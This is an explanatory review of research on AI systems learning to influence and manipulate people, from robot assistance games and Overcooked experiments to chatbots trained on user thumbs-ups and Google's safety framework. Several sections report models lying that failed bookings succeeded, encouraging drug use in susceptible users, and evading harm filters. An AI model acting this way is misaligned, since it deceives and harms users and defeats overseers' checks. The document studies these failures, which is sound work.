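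Tong proves exact theorems for a single round. The analysis of repeated rounds is partial, but it identifies two ways the operator can learn. She can infer from accidents and near misses that the robot's proposals are risky, or she can come to treat its questions as warnings. In the model, she decides whether to step in before she knows that the robot has asked, so a question can change her response only in later rounds.

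*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) changes the assistant's objective instead. It adapts Garber and colleagues' game by giving the assistant separate utility functions, including ones for telling the truth, keeping the off switch working and avoiding irreversible actions. It proves that a small set of these is enough for corrigibility in the adapted game. In the file example, an assistant that put keeping the switch working ahead of its task would always ask. The team would then average 1 instead of 1.75 if the assistant could only ask, and 2 if it could also truthfully say which code it had.

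A truthfulness rule would clearly forbid the false display of a graphics machine. The shortened list of CUDA versions is harder to classify, because every entry on it is true.

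## Do systems trained on human feedback learn to manipulate people?

In experiments, language models trained to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users learned to manipulate them. The models lied about failed bookings and encouraged drug use in users who would thank them for it. They learned to do this without an equation for how users think, which Dragan and her co-authors had given the deceptive arm. There is less evidence about commercial chatbots, because the main recent tests measure whether a chatbot can manipulate people when told to, not whether training taught it to do so unprompted.

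### Learning influence from recordings

Dragan worked on replacing hand-written models of people with data. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used only recordings of people playing together to train a computer player to influence its human partner. The game was a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two cooks put ingredients in pots, plate the soup and deliver it. The merging car's planner assumed that a driver makes her best response, but Hong and colleagues wanted to influence people who play badly, because a cook who always made the best response would not need influencing.

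Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything out on people. It estimates the value $Q$ of each action $u_R$ in each situation $x$. This is the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action $u_R'$ in the next situation $x'$:

$$Q(x,u_R)=r+\gamma\max_{u_R'}Q(x',u_R')$$

Suppose that in one recording a cook puts a plate down beside her partner and earns no points. In another, a cook picks up a plate lying beside her and delivers a soup for 20 points. If the method learns from the second recording that a plate beside the partner is worth 20, then with $\gamma=0.9$ it values putting one there at 18, even though no recorded player gained by doing so. It has combined parts of two games into a way of getting someone to deliver soup. It doesn't need to represent the partner's goals or beliefs, because it treats her reaction as part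 of how the kitchen changes.

Such estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the recordings, so the researchers used a version that lowers the value of unfamiliar actions. Their data included 20 recordings of ordinary play and 5 in which one player had a side task that the other didn't know about. They then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, for example, soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it, so someone playing for the ordinary score would play badly.

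Ten people tested the computer players. The new player scored higher than the players that imitated the recordings and the player trained with simulated partners. In one game, it left a plate near its human partner and went to fetch ingredients, and she dropped her onion to plate the soup. The researchers confirmed that this tactic did not appear in the recordings.

A second version estimated the partner's current strategy from her recent moves. When tomato soup was worth double, it blocked her way to the onions until she seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then returned to its own work. When paired with a scripted cook who always chose onions, it scored about the same as the other computer players, which suggests that its advantage with people came from changing what they did. The recordings for this version included players who knew about the bonus and could try to influence their partners,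 so its behavior is weaker evidence that it invented its strategies.

Hong and colleagues say influence can help or harm people, since a system with the wrong objective can steer them toward worse behaviour. In Overcooked, better play means a higher score, but improvement is harder to define when a system can also change what people want.

### Which preferences should count?

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human's reward parameters $\theta$ stay fixed throughout the game. Russell and Dragan later dropped this assumption with Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the system's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next $\theta$:

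$$P(x^{t+1},\theta^{t+1}\mid x^t,\theta^t,u_R^t)$$

Here $\theta$ covers anything that affects how she judges an outcome, including her beliefs and emotions. A designer now has to decide which $\theta$ should score each step. One choice is what she wants at that moment, and another is what she wanted at the start:

$$U_{\text{now}}=\sum_t r(x^t,u_R^t;\theta^t)\qquad\qquad U_{\text{start}}=\sum_t r(x^t,u_R^t;\theta^0)$$

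In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Bob dislikes this content at first, so the first showing is worth −100 to him. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. He returns to his old self if the system stops. Suppose leaving him alone is always worth 0, and the system makes five choices:

| System's plan | Scored by what Bob wants at the time | Scored by what Bob wanted at the start |
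|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content every time | $-100+4\times100=300$ | $5\times(-100)=-500$ |
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 |

The first objective favours converting Bob, and the second favours leaving him alone. More information about him wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the system's model already includes how he would judge every outcome before and after he changes, whereas the robot's problem in the earlier assistance games was that it lacked information about $\theta$.

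Most people would probably side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could apply to someone who hates her first run and then comes to love running, and many people would welcome a push in that case. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone may not be enough to determine which kind of influence is acceptable.

Scoring everything by a person's original preferences also causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him, it will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues describe another case, Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition has an incentive to push him to become one.

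Developers who train systems on human feedback already choose whether to use a person's original or current preferences, usually without saying so. A recommender system that learns from clicks scores each recommendation by what the user wants when she clicks. A chatbot trained on a reward function learned in advance can be closer to following its user's original preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns from someone who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, it may keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

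Planning less far ahead helps in some cases. A system that considered only its next choice would leave the original Bob alone, because converting him immediately loses 100 points. Over three choices, converting him gains 100 points overall. But Carroll and colleagues found that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people. Each of the eight objectives they compared either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical, often recommending that the system do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

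An earlier study from the same line of work, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), tried penalizing a recommender for changing its users. The researchers scored its recommendations by three sets of preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had under this recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
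| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but poorly on the other two measures. Adding the penalty lowered its score on the first measure by about 30%. The results were similar when the recommender trained on an estimated model of the users. But the users were simulated, so the results can't show how much a real recommender changes people, or which changes they would object to.

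### Training a chatbot for thumbs-ups

Companies can also collect ratings from a chatbot's own users, which is cheaper than paying people to judge its answers. Williams, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2024) tested what this might teach a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, played by another language model, and received positive or negative ratings. Training then made it more likely to give replies like the well-rated ones and less likely to give replies like the badly rated ones.

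The researchers wrote four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different starting points:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Supporting the temptation | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Hiding the failure | To say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
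| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model was almost entirely harmless, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

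The booking conversations test Lang and colleagues' prediction about an assistant whose evaluator sees only part of its work. The user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so a false success message earned a better rating than an honest error message. In the drug conversations, by contrast, the user saw the whole reply, and the chatbot did well by exploiting what the user enjoyed hearing.

#### Finding the users who will reward it

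Most people probably wouldn't give a chatbot high ratings for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the first kind of conversation with only 2% of users giving such ratings. The chatbot learned to encourage those users to take drugs and gave appropriate advice to the rest.

Suppose the 2% give a thumbs-up only when a chatbot encourages drug use, and everyone else gives one only for sensible advice. A chatbot that never encourages drug use gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users, and one that always does gets it from 2%. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and encourages only the 2% gets a thumbs-up from everyone, so training favours targeting even though it affects very few people.

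This depends on how reliably the chatbot can identify the susceptible users. If 90% of them describe themselves in some distinctive way but only 1% of other users do, encouraging only the users who fit the description gets a thumbs-up from 98.8% of all users, which is slightly better than never encouraging anyone. If 5% of other users fit the description, the rate falls to 94.9%, which is worse than never encouraging anyone.

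In the experiment, background descriptions made susceptible users sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other users sound independent. The chatbot still learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, but the two groups may have been easier to tell apart than they would be in real life. However, a real chatbot with a long memory of its users would have more clues about who is susceptible.

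#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data.

They then had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that a booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by casting doubt on the weather in New York. This was harder for users to detect, because they would eventually discover a false booking at the airport but might never learn that the tool had failed if they decided not to travel.

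In the drug and political conversations, the filter removed much of the obviously bad material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline replies. In the booking and advice conversations, the filter often missed the manipulation.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the test scores were the same as the original model's. A larger test wouldn't necessarily help, because the chatbot behaves badly only when a conversation contains signs that the user is susceptible, and general test questions may not contain any. Adding safety examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour.

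Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and often described a plan to manipulate or deceive the user for their own good. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They don't treat it as firm proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

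#### Were the users realistic?

The main objection is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. In one of the four settings, users who tried something harmful had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a chatbot trained on such ratings can learn to exploit them, but not how many real people give them.

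Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority would be enough. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's ratings led language models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit individually, since a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, but it can still learn tricks that work on most of them.

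### Influence without a model of the person

The 2016 car's influence on drivers came from one identifiable term in its planning equation. A language model has no corresponding term. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's parameters $w$ in the direction

$$\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(u_R\mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_w(u_R\mid x)$ is the probability of giving reply $u_R$ in situation $x$. The method that Williams and colleagues used has a different formula, but it too makes well-rated replies more likely. The rating $R$ already includes whatever the reply did to the user, such as informing her or convincing her of something false. Training rewards both in the same way if they earn the same rating.

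A chatbot's replies can vary randomly at first, and some of them mislead people. Training reinforces the replies that people rate highly, whether or not they mislead. The chatbot may develop an internal model of its users during training, but engineers can't inspect that model directly the way they could with Dragan's deceptive robot arm.

The learned Overcooked player falls between the two. Its second version represents the partner's strategy as a short list of numbers, so engineers know where that information is stored. But the numbers have no labels, and the researchers didn't write a rule for exploiting them.

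### What have newer studies measured?

The 2024 experiment used models that are old and small by current standards. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five turns or read a set of information cards. Afterwards, they rated their views again and chose whether to act on them, including by committing money.

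The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition, it was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, it had the same kind of goal but had to avoid deception and invented facts. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison wasn't between biased and balanced information.

Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people when told to, and that conversations with it could change beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by subject and country, so a test on British voters may poorly predict the results for financial advice in India.

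The model's use of manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how much people changed. This makes safety testing harder, since a company can count manipulative phrases before releasing a model but can't easily measure their effects on the public. A change of mind in these studies also isn't proof of manipulation, because good arguments can change minds too, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

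In earlier experiments, a model's persuasiveness depended more on how many facts it gave than on tailoring its message to each person. This is consistent with the targeting result, because those experiments tailored arguments to people, while the thumbs-up training determined which people received harmful advice.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, looks at whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried almost every time when the topic was controversial or a conspiracy theory, and less often when it was clearly harmful. In the follow-up, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini models had become worse. The difference between companies suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour, and that it doesn't disappear just because models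 become more capable.

These studies measure what a model can or will do for someone with an agenda. To find out whether training on real users' ratings teaches manipulation, researchers would need to compare a model before and after that training and check how it treats different kinds of users.

### How do laboratories handle the risk?

Some laboratories now include manipulation in their plans for severe AI risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) lists persuasion and manipulation as one of seven areas of risk and strategic deception as another. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the third version of its safety framework that September.

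Dragan, who directs the company's work on AI safety and alignment, co-wrote *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company's public account of safety work on its latest major model.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines a critical level of manipulative ability. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably cause severe additional harm. Google must then assess the risk and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model publicly. The company calls this level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

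The framework recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but it doesn't recommend the stricter security it sets for models that can greatly speed up AI research. Google reasons that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society has ways to defend itself. This is plausible for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but less reassuring when a chatbot treats a few vulnerable people differently from everyone else in private conversations.

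Google also classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Nobody did this in the thumbs-up experiment. The simulated users wanted help or approval, and the training rewarded good ratings, which the model could get through manipulation. The framework has a separate category for misaligned models, but the first threshold in that category concerns a model's ability to evade oversight and undermine human control. A chatbot could lie about a booking without coming close to that threshold. Google says its other safety practices cover risks outside the framework, which deals only with the most serious ones.

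*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the new version of the framework an improvement but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability. This matters especially for manipulation, because applying the critical level requires judging which situations are high-stakes and how much change is substantial.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the manipulation level. A separate part on alignment covers specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Lying to get a thumbs-up is an example of this, so a company that tests for manipulation only by instructing its models to manipulate people could miss it.
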